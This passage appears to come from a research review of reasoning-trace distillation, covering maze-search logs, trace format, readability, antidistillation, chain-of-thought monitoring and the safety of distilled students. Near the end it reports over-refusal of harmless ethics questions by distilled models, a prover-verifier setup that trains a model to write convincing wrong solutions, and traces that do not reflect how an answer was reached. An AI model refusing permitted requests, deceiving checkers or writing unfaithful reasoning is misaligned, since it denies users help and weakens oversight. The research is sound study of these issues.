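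Most of the interleaved traces' advantage over R1's came from avoiding harm. Interleaved traces beat no training by only 1.3 points, whereas R1's traces lowered the student's score by 5.3. More than half of that loss came from GPQA Diamond, where the score fell to 12.9%, about half of what random guessing among four options would give, so the student probably failed to finish many answers. The R1 set also had 1,000 full traces, while the interleaved set had 180 plus the first 128 tokens of failed attempts, so the student had less opportunity to learn bad habits from the interleaved set.

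A later version of the paper, which calls the method Interleaved-Policy Distillation, addresses that objection. According to the summary in *Reasoning Traces Tailored for Small Models*, the method raised Qwen3-0.6B's average on seven tests from 24.55% to 29.72% and beat alternatives with similar training budgets. Changing the text during generation worked better than filtering finished traces or ignoring certain tokens when calculating the loss. Traces made for Qwen3-0.6B did not help Qwen3-1.7B or small models from other families, so a developer has to generate a new set for each student.

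Other researchers mix the two models without a fixed threshold. *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) draws each token from a weighted average of the student's and teacher's probabilities. It reports better results than SFT on teacher traces, on-policy distillation, or the two in sequence. In *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026), the student writes until it proposes a token outside the teacher's leading candidates. The teacher then writes until it proposes a token among the student's leading candidates.

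### Larger students and larger datasets

Few experiments have tested these methods on large students. The largest student in the REDIST experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the *TraceForge* student had 9 billion. REDIST's advantage didn't clearly shrink with student size across the sizes tested. On 2Wiki, it beat training on the student's own correct traces by 18.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 16.5 for Qwen3-8B. Selection by RSR worked at least as well for the 14-billion-parameter student as for the smaller ones.

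In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained students with up to 32 billion parameters on about 1,000 traces, either from R1 or from the student itself. The students could already reason at length. The table shows the average over five mathematics tests.

| Student | Before | R1 traces | Own traces, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 59.3 | 51.4 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek's 7B Qwen student | 40.7 | 43.4 | 40.7 |
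| DeepSeek's 14B Qwen student | 48.3 | 51.8 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek's 32B Qwen student | 51.6 | 57.2 | 50.9 |

The outside traces helped the larger students most, but size may not be the reason. DeepSeek had already trained its three students on R1's data, so R1's traces resembled their earlier training data. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which did worse with R1's traces, had been trained to reason differently. The comparison also favors R1 on accuracy, because Fan and colleagues shortened the self-generated traces to save tokens and replaced about a third of them with direct answers.

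The amount of data may matter as much as the student's size. With 5,000 problems, all five students in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* learned more from R1 than from gpt-oss-120B. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 28.1% with R1's traces and 15.2% with gpt-oss's. With about 500,000 problems, Li, Xi and colleagues found that gpt-oss was the better teacher, even though its traces had the higher loss. The experiments used different problems, and only the larger one removed wrong answers. Those differences could explain the reversal, but a student may also need many examples to get used to an unfamiliar style before it can benefit from the reasoning. In that case, fit would matter most when traces are scarce. Training one student on 5,000 and then 500,000 traces from each teacher would show whether the ranking reverses.

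## What do traces written by a search algorithm show?

A trace in ordinary language is hard to grade step by step, because a sentence such as "maybe try something else" is neither right nor wrong. Some researchers instead train students on logs of a search algorithm to find out how much the content of a trace matters. The algorithm's rules determine which steps are legal, so a short program can check every step in the training data and in the traces the student later writes.

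In the best-known of these experiments, students trained on logs from the wrong mazes found paths about as well as students trained on logs from the right mazes. Later work suggests this happens only when a student can solve the problem with little written work.

### From a maze to training text

Most of these experiments use A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path between two points. It keeps a list of cells it has discovered but not yet explored. For each cell, it adds the number of steps from the start to an estimate of the steps remaining, which is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It then explores the cell with the lowest total.

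*Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the log with a 3 × 3 maze. The start is at (0, 2), the goal is at (1, 0), and a wall blocks (1, 2). In the log, "create" means A* has discovered a cell and "close" means it has explored one. Each entry gives the cell's coordinates, the number of steps from the start and the estimated number of steps remaining. A "c" marks the last two as costs.

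| Log entry | What A* does |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | Lists the start, which is 3 steps from the goal |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | Explores the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Lists its only open neighbor |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Explores that neighbor |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | Lists one new cell, with a total of 3 |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Lists another, also with a total of 3 |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | Breaks the tie and explores (0, 0) |
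| create 1 0 c3 c0 | Lists the goal |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | Reaches the goal and stops |

A training example consists of a description of the maze, this log, and the path: (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0).

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that replays such a log and rejects it at the first illegal step. Here, "create 1 2" would fail because that cell is a wall, and "close 2 2" would fail because A* never listed that cell. A trace is valid if every step is legal, the log reaches the goal, and the path matches the log. The program grades the path separately, counting it as correct if it reaches the goal through open cells, even if it isn't the shortest.

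### Searchformer

Lehnert and colleagues at Meta tested whether such logs help a student plan. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch. Some learned to write the log and then the path, and others only the path.

The logs made the output 10 to 100 times as long, which gave the students many more chances to make a mistake. Yet students trained on logs solved more mazes than path-only students, and the gap was widest with 100,000 training examples or fewer. Even the smallest log-trained student, with 15 million parameters, beat a path-only student with 175 million. Path-only students matched the weakest log-trained ones only with far more data.

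The advantage was smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. Students with 45 million parameters found the best solution to 90.8% of 200 test puzzles when trained with logs and 86.8% when trained without them. A student with 757 million parameters, trained only on paths, reached 92.2%.

The researchers then had the 45-million-parameter student write 32 solutions to each training puzzle and retrained it on the shortest log that led to an optimal solution. After three rounds, this model, called Searchformer, found an optimal solution to 93.7% of the puzzles. Its logs were 26.8% shorter than those of A*.

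Lehnert and colleagues argue that the logs helped because the student could carry out the search as it wrote. But they compared correct logs only with no logs, so the improvement could have come from some other benefit of writing a long text first.

### Logs from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues ran the missing comparison, using students based on the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reduced the vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters, and started from random weights. They trained each student on 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 cells. In the swapped set, each maze kept its own correct path but was paired with the search log from a different maze.

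There were two kinds of training maze. Wilson's algorithm makes mazes without loops, so there is only one direct route between any two cells. The other kind, copied from Searchformer, has walls placed at random over 30% to 50% of the grid. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes that each student solved. Kruskal and depth-first mazes also have no loops, while Drunkard mazes look like caves, with open chambers and many routes.

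| Training mazes | Logs | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

On Wilson mazes, the model trained on swapped logs scored 3.4 points higher than the one trained on correct logs. That difference could be chance, since repeating the random-wall training from different starting weights changed scores by up to 8.7 points. The 73-point difference between training on swapped logs and training without logs is far too large to be chance. The 33-point gap on Drunkard mazes also seems real, although it shrank to 21.5 points in the repeated runs.

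Students trained on correct logs may do badly on unfamiliar mazes because they have trouble writing the log itself. Of the students trained on random-wall mazes, the one with correct logs wrote malformed text in 31% of its responses, compared with 4% for the one with swapped logs. Valmeekam and colleagues also cite a companion study, *Performative Thinking?* (2025), in which a student trained on Wilson mazes solved five of 100 problems that had nothing but open space between start and goal. It often wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. A student trained on swapped logs can write a typical log for any maze and then write the path.

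### Valid traces and correct paths

The students trained on correct logs sometimes found the right path after writing an invalid log. A valid log preceded 97.7% of the Wilson student's correct paths on Wilson mazes and 81.1% of the random-wall student's correct paths on random-wall mazes.

The link between correct paths and valid logs weakened on harder mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another student on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose logs had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of its correct paths followed valid logs. When mazes needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and 51.8% of its correct paths followed valid logs.

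Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between correct paths and valid logs. The students then trained further with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes of the same kind. The random-wall student trained on correct logs improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own kind of maze, but the share of its correct paths with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson student trained on correct logs kept producing valid logs, but it improved less than the one trained on swapped logs, which went from 83.3% to 99.5%.

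A student may have relied on its trace even when the trace is invalid and the answer is correct. The checker rejects a whole log for one illegal step, even on a branch unrelated to the final path. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examines how such errors affect the answer, using artificial school arithmetic problems. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid traces. Nearly half of those traces were malformed, but in 377 cases a step had used the wrong quantity. In 353 of the 377, a student that relied fully on its trace would still have got the right answer, because the step gave the right value anyway or a later multiplication by zero erased the mistake.

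*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) also gives direct evidence that pretrained models use their traces. It had three language models choose moves in a board game, deleted parts of their reasoning, and let them choose again. The deletions changed the models' moves, so the text influenced the decision.

### Why an irrelevant log might help

Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a student needs consistent traces more than meaningful ones. They trained students on 50,000 Wilson mazes with different shares of swapped logs. Accuracy fell to 64.7% with a quarter of the logs swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters, but with every log swapped it matched or exceeded the result for correct logs. If only the logs' content mattered, accuracy should have kept falling as more logs were swapped.

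The U-shaped curve could also mean that students learn whether to trust the log. A student can read the path from the log when every log is correct, but has to work it out from the maze when every log is swapped. A mixture rewards both strategies some of the time, so the student may learn neither well.

But a student that ignored its log should do no better than one trained without logs, which solved 10.0% of Wilson mazes. The student with swapped logs solved 83.3%, so it must have gained something else from them, possibly general knowledge of mazes. Even a log from the wrong maze shows which coordinates are next to each other and how the distance to a goal changes with each move.

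Another possibility is that writing more tokens helps by giving the model more computation, even if the text means nothing. Researchers study this with filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that on certain tasks a transformer could do as well with dots as with a real trace.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found the effect in large models that had no special training. With filler tokens, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31.1% to 61.0%, and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. They then copied DeepSeek V3's internal values at the filler tokens in one problem to the same positions in another. This changed the answer in 34.7% of 409 pairs, so the model was storing something about the problem there. On a simpler addition task, regular sequences such as "1 2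 3 4 5" worked about ten points better than scrambled ones, which fits the idea that consistent form matters.

Filler tokens only give a model room for more work in parallel, however, because they are the same whatever the model has calculated. When a model writes down an intermediate result instead, it can feed that result back through all its layers, which lets it carry out a long chain of calculations in which each depends on the last. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* notes that transformers with filler tokens stay within TC⁰, a complexity class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, whereas a trace with intermediate results can take them beyond it.

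Training a student on logs of the same length made of dots would show how much of the 73-point gain comes from extra computation and how much from learning about mazes. In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) speculate more broadly that intermediate tokens help a model fit itself to the solutions, whether or not a person can make sense of the tokens.

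### Problems that need more steps

If an irrelevant trace helps only with work that a model can do in parallel, it should not help on problems with long chains of dependent steps. Puduppully and colleagues test this with arithmetic problems. In a typical problem, each manatee has 18 of one organ, the number of manatees in a salt marsh is 3 more than that, and the model must find the total number of organs in the marsh. Each problem needs a known number of operations, and numbers wrap around to 0 after 22, so 21 + 18 is 16.

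The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. Besides swapping traces, they scrambled the tokens in the first part of each trace and left the rest intact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
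| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The student with swapped traces did well on average only because most of the problems were short. It correctly answered nearly every problem with up to four operations but only 30% of those with 11, and on problems with 15 it scored close to what it would have by always answering zero. It also did slightly worse than the student with no traces. So in this task, swapped traces did not help the student solve problems it couldn't work out without them.

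The scrambled traces fit the same explanation. In a 15-operation problem, scrambling the first 10% of sentences hides only one or two steps, and even students without traces can compute that many steps internally. Scrambling 30% of the sentences in a 20-operation problem hides about six steps, and accuracy falls by almost half.

### Pretrained students

A model trained only on mazes may have little in common with a student pretrained on much of the internet. To address this objection, Valmeekam and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* logs written as English sentences.

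| Logs | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| None | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The researchers call these results largely consistent with the earlier ones because the student improved greatly with swapped logs. But it improved just as much with no logs, so the swapped logs don't explain the improvement. On depth-first mazes, correct logs beat swapped ones by 22.7 points. On Drunkard mazes, the student did worst with swapped logs, the reverse of the result for small students. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen may have already been trained on mazes and needed only to learn the answer format. They also report that pretrained students in their companion work on question answering behaved similarly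 to the small maze students.

The results for Qwen3-8B are easier to reconcile with those of Li, Cao and colleagues, whose pretrained student lost nearly all its gain when they shuffled the steps in its training traces. Competition mathematics requires long chains of dependent steps, so a student can't skip the written work as it can in a familiar maze. Shuffling also breaks the connection between consecutive steps, which swapping preserves because it keeps each log in order.

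The amount of training may matter too. Li, Cao and colleagues' student could already use what it had written in later steps, and a few thousand bad examples could disrupt that habit without teaching it another way to solve the problems. The maze students started without that habit, and they had 500,000 examples from which to learn that the log was useless.

It is less clear what these findings mean for the strongest models. The researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) all accepted that failures on certain reasoning tasks, especially in small open models, may not carry over to the newest models.

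### How the search is written down

A correct log can also be hard to learn from because of its format. To choose the next cell to close, a student that imitates A* has to find every "create" entry without a matching "close" entry, then compare their totals. In a long log, those entries may be thousands of tokens apart.

Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues studied this problem in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026), using a transformer of about 6 million parameters. In one task, the model walks through a tree and must return to a parent once it has visited all the children. An ordinary depth-first log records each visited child in a different place, so the model has to find them all. If it finds each one independently with probability *r*, it finds all *k* with probability *r*ᵏ. With *r* = 0.99, that is 85% for 16 children but only 53% for 64. When the researchers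 rewrote the log to list the visited children at each step, the model learned depth-first search just as well as breadth-first search, which had been easy from the start.

*Transformers in the Dark* (2026) uses a similar format. Every step lists all the unvisited states with a number for each, so the model only has to predict a number. The solver-generated trace for making 19 from 3, 5 and 8 similarly repeats the numbers still available, in entries such as "left 8 15".

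A student trained on search logs may learn to rely on irrelevant history, even when each step contains all the necessary information. Phua and colleagues showed this with 3-SAT problems, in which the solver must set 50 variables to true or false so that about 200 conditions all hold. The model chose what to try and when to backtrack, while ordinary software worked out the consequences of each choice and detected contradictions. Whether the model should backtrack depends only on the current settings, but when two searches had reached the same settings by different routes, the model's preferred next action was the same only 71% of the time.

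The researchers tried two remedies, preventing the model from attending to earlier steps and replacing full logs with separate examples of single steps. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, first with the whole log in view and then with only the problem and its current state.

| Training method | Whole log in view | Current state only |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs, ordinary attention | 16.5 | 4.8 |
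| Full logs, earlier steps hidden | 28.9 | 93.4 |
| 5,000 single steps | – | 69.3 |
| 100,000 single steps | – | 93.0 |

All four models learned from the same 5,000 solver runs. The single-step examples changed only how the runs were presented, and with enough of them the model did about as well as with the modified attention. However, the model only had to react to contradictions the software had already found, and attempts to teach it to foresee dead ends failed.

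Format may not fully explain why breadth-first search is easier to learn than depth-first search. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, also found this difference in graph neural networks, and it remained after they controlled for the length and complexity of the traces. They suggest that training favors algorithms whose steps can run in parallel, whereas depth-first search has to take its steps in order. Phua and colleagues removed the difference for transformers on simple trees by rewriting the logs, so format was the main obstacle at least in that setting.

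The A* logs in *Beyond Semantics* scatter the necessary information this way. In 18% of responses from the student trained on correct random-wall logs, the first error was closing a cell that wasn't on the list of discovered cells, as you might expect from a model that has lost track of that list. Swapped logs may therefore have matched correct ones partly because the correct ones were hard to follow. Repeating the full list at every step would make the logs much longer, but it would test more fairly whether correct content helps.

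## Do the traces that people find clear also teach best?

In the main study comparing how readable traces are with how well they teach, the traces that people found hardest to follow produced the best student models. The clearer traces also left out much of the working, which may explain their weaker results better than their clarity does.

### Four kinds of trace for the same questions

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, used CoTemp QA, a set of questions about events that overlap in time. One question lists Stine Bosse's employers with their dates and asks where else she worked while she was at TDC, from September 2004 to February 2006. Two companies fit, Tryg and Alka, which both employed her from 2002 to 2011. The researchers trained students on four kinds of trace:

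- DeepSeek-R1's own traces. For this question, the trace compares the dates of nine other employers with the TDC period, one by one.
- Summaries of R1's traces in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.
- Explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterward, with the question, R1's trace and R1's answer in view.
- Decomposed traces, which a program filled in from a template. They name the relation in time (here "during") and quote the facts that contain the answer.

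In a companion paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Bhambri and colleagues report that R1's traces produced the most accurate student for three of the four models they trained, but not for Qwen3-8B. The decomposed traces did worse than R1's traces, the summaries and the explanations.

The researchers also recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. Each person rated five traces, all of one kind, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives some of the ratings.

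| | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Decomposed traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Understood why the model gave its answer | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Saw no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

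R1's traces averaged 3.39 across the six questions about interpretability. That was the lowest score of the four but still above the midpoint of the scale, so people found the traces more tiring than incomprehensible. The ratings measure only impressions, and the study didn't test whether readers of one kind of trace were better at spotting a wrong answer. Its questions were also simple enough for people without special training.

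The decomposed traces are easy to follow partly because they contain so little. In the TDC example, the trace only quotes the two facts with the right dates. A student that learns to write this way has to compare all the dates internally before it writes the first fact, whereas a student trained on R1's traces can compare them in writing. The summaries leave out much of the same work, and compressed traces also tend to produce weaker students. A fairer test of clarity would compare R1's traces with equally complete ones that a good writer had edited for clarity.

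### Correct traces and correct answers

The template also let the researchers check each trace automatically. Every question in the dataset comes with its relation and relevant facts, so a program can compare these with the ones in a student's trace. The researchers trained some students on correct decomposed traces and others on traces with the wrong relation and facts. Both sets of traces ended in the right answer. The table shows the percentage of CoTemp questions answered correctly, and how often the students trained on correct traces got each part of the trace right.

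| Student | Answers without traces | Incorrect traces | Correct traces | Relation right | Facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 63.9 | 52.9 | 47.1 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 45.6 | 39.6 | 39.1 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 60.0 | 81.2 |

Correct traces never beat bare answers on this test. On MARCO, a test that pairs real search queries with web passages, correct traces worked best for both small students, although for Llama they beat bare answers by only 0.3 points. On bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles, bare answers worked best.

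Bhambri and colleagues highlight that correct traces led to correct solutions on only 28% of test problems. That figure appears to be a share of all test problems, including those where the trace was wrong, and the small students often named the wrong relation. It therefore doesn't mean that correct traces led to wrong answers 72% of the time. The paper's figures for correct traces followed by wrong answers can't be shares of all problems, because on MARCO, for example, the Llama student's figure is 94.8%, but that student answered 33.7% of the questions correctly.

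A statistical test in the paper found no significant link between correct traces and correct answers, but it covered only students trained on incorrect traces. Those students had learned from thousands of examples in which the trace pointed to the wrong fact but the answer was right, so you would expect a weak link. The maze experiments found a similarly weak link between valid traces and correct paths.

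### Putting the conclusion first

Some researchers have tried to write traces that people can use but student models can't learn much from, so that companies can show their models' reasoning without helping competitors copy the models. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed self-talk such as "Hmm" and "let me think" from existing traces and moved each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that lead to it.

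In the puzzle of making 19 from 3, 5 and 8, a reformulated trace might begin "The product 3 × 8 leads to the target" and then give the calculation. Mathematicians often state a result before its proof, and a reader can follow either order. But a student model that learns to put the result first has to predict it before writing the steps that would help it get there.

The table shows how students did after training on about 17,000 original or reformulated traces. The average covers AIME, MATH500, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond.

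| Student | AIME 2024, original | AIME 2024, reformulated | Average, original | Average, reformulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.7 | 22.1 | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.0 | 12.3 | 46.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.8 | 25.8 | 60.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.2 | 46.9 | 69.8 | 63.7 |

Every student did worse on every test when trained on the reformulated traces instead of the originals. More data didn't solve the problem. With about 114,000 traces from another dataset, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.1% after training on the originals and 43.6% after training on the reformulated versions. The 43.6% is lower than the 49.9% it reached with 17,000 original traces.

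Ding and colleagues always removed the self-talk and changed the order together, so we can't tell from their results which change made the traces worse training data. Earlier experiments suggest it was the order. Li, Cao and colleagues found that deleting words such as "wait" reduced student performance only slightly, while Lee and colleagues found that traces that stated the answer early made poor training data. Training a student on traces without self-talk but in the original order would show which change was responsible.

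The evidence that people lose little when traces are reformulated is weaker. In a questionnaire, 31 people each compared four pairs of traces, and two of the pairs contained an original and its reformulated version. Most judged the two versions about equally informative. They weren't asked which version was easier to follow or check.

### Shorter and more polished traces

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, change the teacher's writing as it is generated. They combine the teacher's probability for each possible next token with that of a small model:

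new probability ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1 − γ) × (small model's probability)^γ

The small model stands in for a student, and γ sets how much influence it has. Suppose the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6 and "So" 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.01 and 0.99. With γ at 0.65, the probability of "Wait" falls to about 5%. The method removes text that is much more likely under the teacher than under the small model, and a student often has the most to learn from that text.

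In one example, a plane has 12 rows of eight seats and passengers may use only three quarters of them. The ordinary teacher finds that 24 seats stay empty, then solves the problem another way and rechecks each product. The combined model reaches the answer in four steps. Allouah and colleagues describe its traces as usually more compressed and polished, with most of the hesitation and repetition gone.

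The teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, the student scored 57% after training on ordinary traces and 39% after training on the combined model's traces. On MATH, its scores were 15% and 9%. The teacher's GSM8K score also fell, from 87% to 82%, so the new traces contained more wrong answers.

Polish probably explains only part of the student's 18-point drop. The researchers trained another student on the same traces but gave more weight to those whose training updates would also reduce the loss on a separate set of problems. This student reached 49% on GSM8K, recovering more than half of the drop. Some of the other traces were garbled. In a separate training run, removing traces that repeated one token many times in a row or contained characters from an unexpected script raised the student's score by 5.5 points, to about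 37%.

Making traces less readable can reduce their teaching value too. An older defense, antidistillation sampling, steers the teacher away from text that would improve a student. It cut the student's GSM8K score to 34%. The resulting traces are sometimes filled with the word "raid". A third method, which rewrites finished traces, reportedly cut a student's score from 57.7% to 8.6%. Allouah and colleagues found that the median rewritten trace in that method's published GSM8K data had two words, down from 240.

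Readable text can also teach well. Commercial providers usually show summaries instead of their models' full traces. Llama-3.2-3B scored between 52% and 55% on GSM8K after training on reasoning text from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 3% after training on questions and answers alone. On the harder MATH problems, it scored 12% to 16% with the reasoning text and 11% without it. These teachers are stronger than the 7-billion-parameter teacher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability.

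Together, the experiments suggest that students need intermediate results written down before the conclusions that depend on them, but they don't show that students benefit from confusing prose.

### Reading a trace to check it

Companies also use traces for oversight. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists monitoring of the company's agents' reasoning steps among several layers of defense. Monitoring depends on text that a person or another model can follow, but training that rewards only the final answer doesn't favor such text, because a clear trace and a muddled one with the same answer earn the same reward.

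In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-4-family models on grade-school mathematics. Reinforcement learning for correct answers alone made solutions more accurate but harder for people to check in limited time. The researchers then trained a small model, the verifier, to recognize correct solutions, and rewarded the larger model for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In a second role, the larger model had to write convincing wrong solutions, which gave the verifier practice at catching errors.

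As this training went on, people became better at judging the honest solutions and worse at judging the deceptive ones. The model was also less accurate than one trained for correctness alone, a loss of accuracy the researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes to avoid this loss by training one model to solve the problem and a second to translate the solution into a form that is easier to check.

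Traces that suit a human reader may not suit a model that checks them. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models progressively longer openings of a stronger model's trace, had them finish the problem each time, and averaged their accuracy. Across 12 reasoning models, longer traces generally helped more (a correlation of 0.68), and more accurate models' traces helped slightly less (−0.39). The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness, while R1 ranked third.

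Small models were also better at spotting wrong mathematics traces from models that ranked high on this measure. The pattern did not hold for graduate-level science once the researchers accounted for length, probably because the small models lacked the facts they needed. So the repetition that tires a person may help a weak model check a calculation. But helping a small model finish a problem is different from training it, and the student models in Li, Xi and colleagues' study learned more from gpt-oss than from R1.

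### Readability and faithfulness

A trace can be easy to read without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the model actually produced its answer. In a study by Bhambri and colleagues, a Llama student trained on incorrect traces was asked where a man had worked in 1965 and 1966 besides Haigazian University. It wrote that the relevant fact was his job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then gave the right answer, the History Museum of Armenia. Each sentence is clear, but the stated fact can't be the reason for the answer.

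The human ratings don't measure faithfulness in this sense. Two of the survey questions are labeled as measuring faithfulness, but they cover whether the reasoning has gaps and whether it fits the supplied facts. GPT-4o-mini's explanations scored about 4.3 on both, even though GPT-4o-mini wrote them after R1 had already answered.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) separate faithfulness from two properties that are easier to measure. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. They argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because researchers can't yet read a model's internal computation as a reasoning process.

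Emmons and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score traces in which models solved hard problems correctly. It gave R1's traces 99.2% for legibility and 98.1% for coverage. These scores aren't directly comparable with the much lower human ratings of R1's traces, because the two scales measure different things. Gemini's instructions don't penalize length or wrong turns as long as the text remains understandable, whereas survey participants were asked whether they could anticipate the next step and how hard they had to work.

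Editing a trace for readers can also make it less faithful. When Ding and colleagues move a conclusion ahead of its derivation, they may keep all the information, but the reader can no longer tell whether the model derived the result or started from it. Bhambri and colleagues recommend generating explanations for users separately from the traces used in training. These may be easier to read, but someone checking how the model reached its answer would still need the original trace.

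## What happens to a student's safety when it learns from reasoning traces?

Traces that teach mathematics or coding rarely contain anything dangerous, but students that train on them often become more willing to help with harmful requests. Other kinds of safety can improve or get worse. Unsafe teachers can't be the only cause of the declines in safety, because some students end up less safe than their teachers, and others become less safe after training on solutions that people wrote.

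Researchers test several properties separately:

- Refusal: whether a model declines harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.
- Toxicity: how abusive or hateful its text is, usually according to an automatic classifier.
- Bias: whether it agrees with stereotypes about groups of people.
- Privacy: whether it reveals personal details that appear earlier in a conversation.
- Honesty about uncertainty: whether it admits that it can't know something, such as news from after its training.

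### Distilled students and ordinary chat models

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with chat models of similar size. Four of the reasoning models were DeepSeek's R1 students. Others were s1.1 models, trained by SFT on about 1,000 traces, or models trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers scored only the final answers, not the reasoning. Lower scores are better in every row of the table except the one on recent events.

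| Measure (%) | Chat models | R1 students | s1.1 models | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.72 | 20.28 | 41.93 | 31.37 |
| Toxicity, instructions to avoid it | 13.46 | 13.77 | 40.89 | 20.89 |
| Stereotyping, neutral instructions | 4.91 | 10.50 | 4.46 | 14.40 |
| Stereotyping, instructions to ignore content rules | 1.82 | 8.75 | 6.85 | 11.15 |
| Refused harmless ethics questions | 0.52 | 32.00 | 82.73 | 15.77 |
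| Declined questions about events after training | 24.52 | 8.15 | 77.39 | 16.66 |
| Leaked private data after examples of refusing | 22.36 | 5.12 | 82.72 | – |
| Leaked private data after examples of leaking | 96.53 | 49.70 | 88.17 | – |

On harmful requests, the R1 students had a safety score of 20%, compared with 80% for the chat models. They were better at protecting private data. They refused too many harmless moral questions but tried to answer most questions about events they couldn't know about, so whether they were more or less cautious depended on the type of question.

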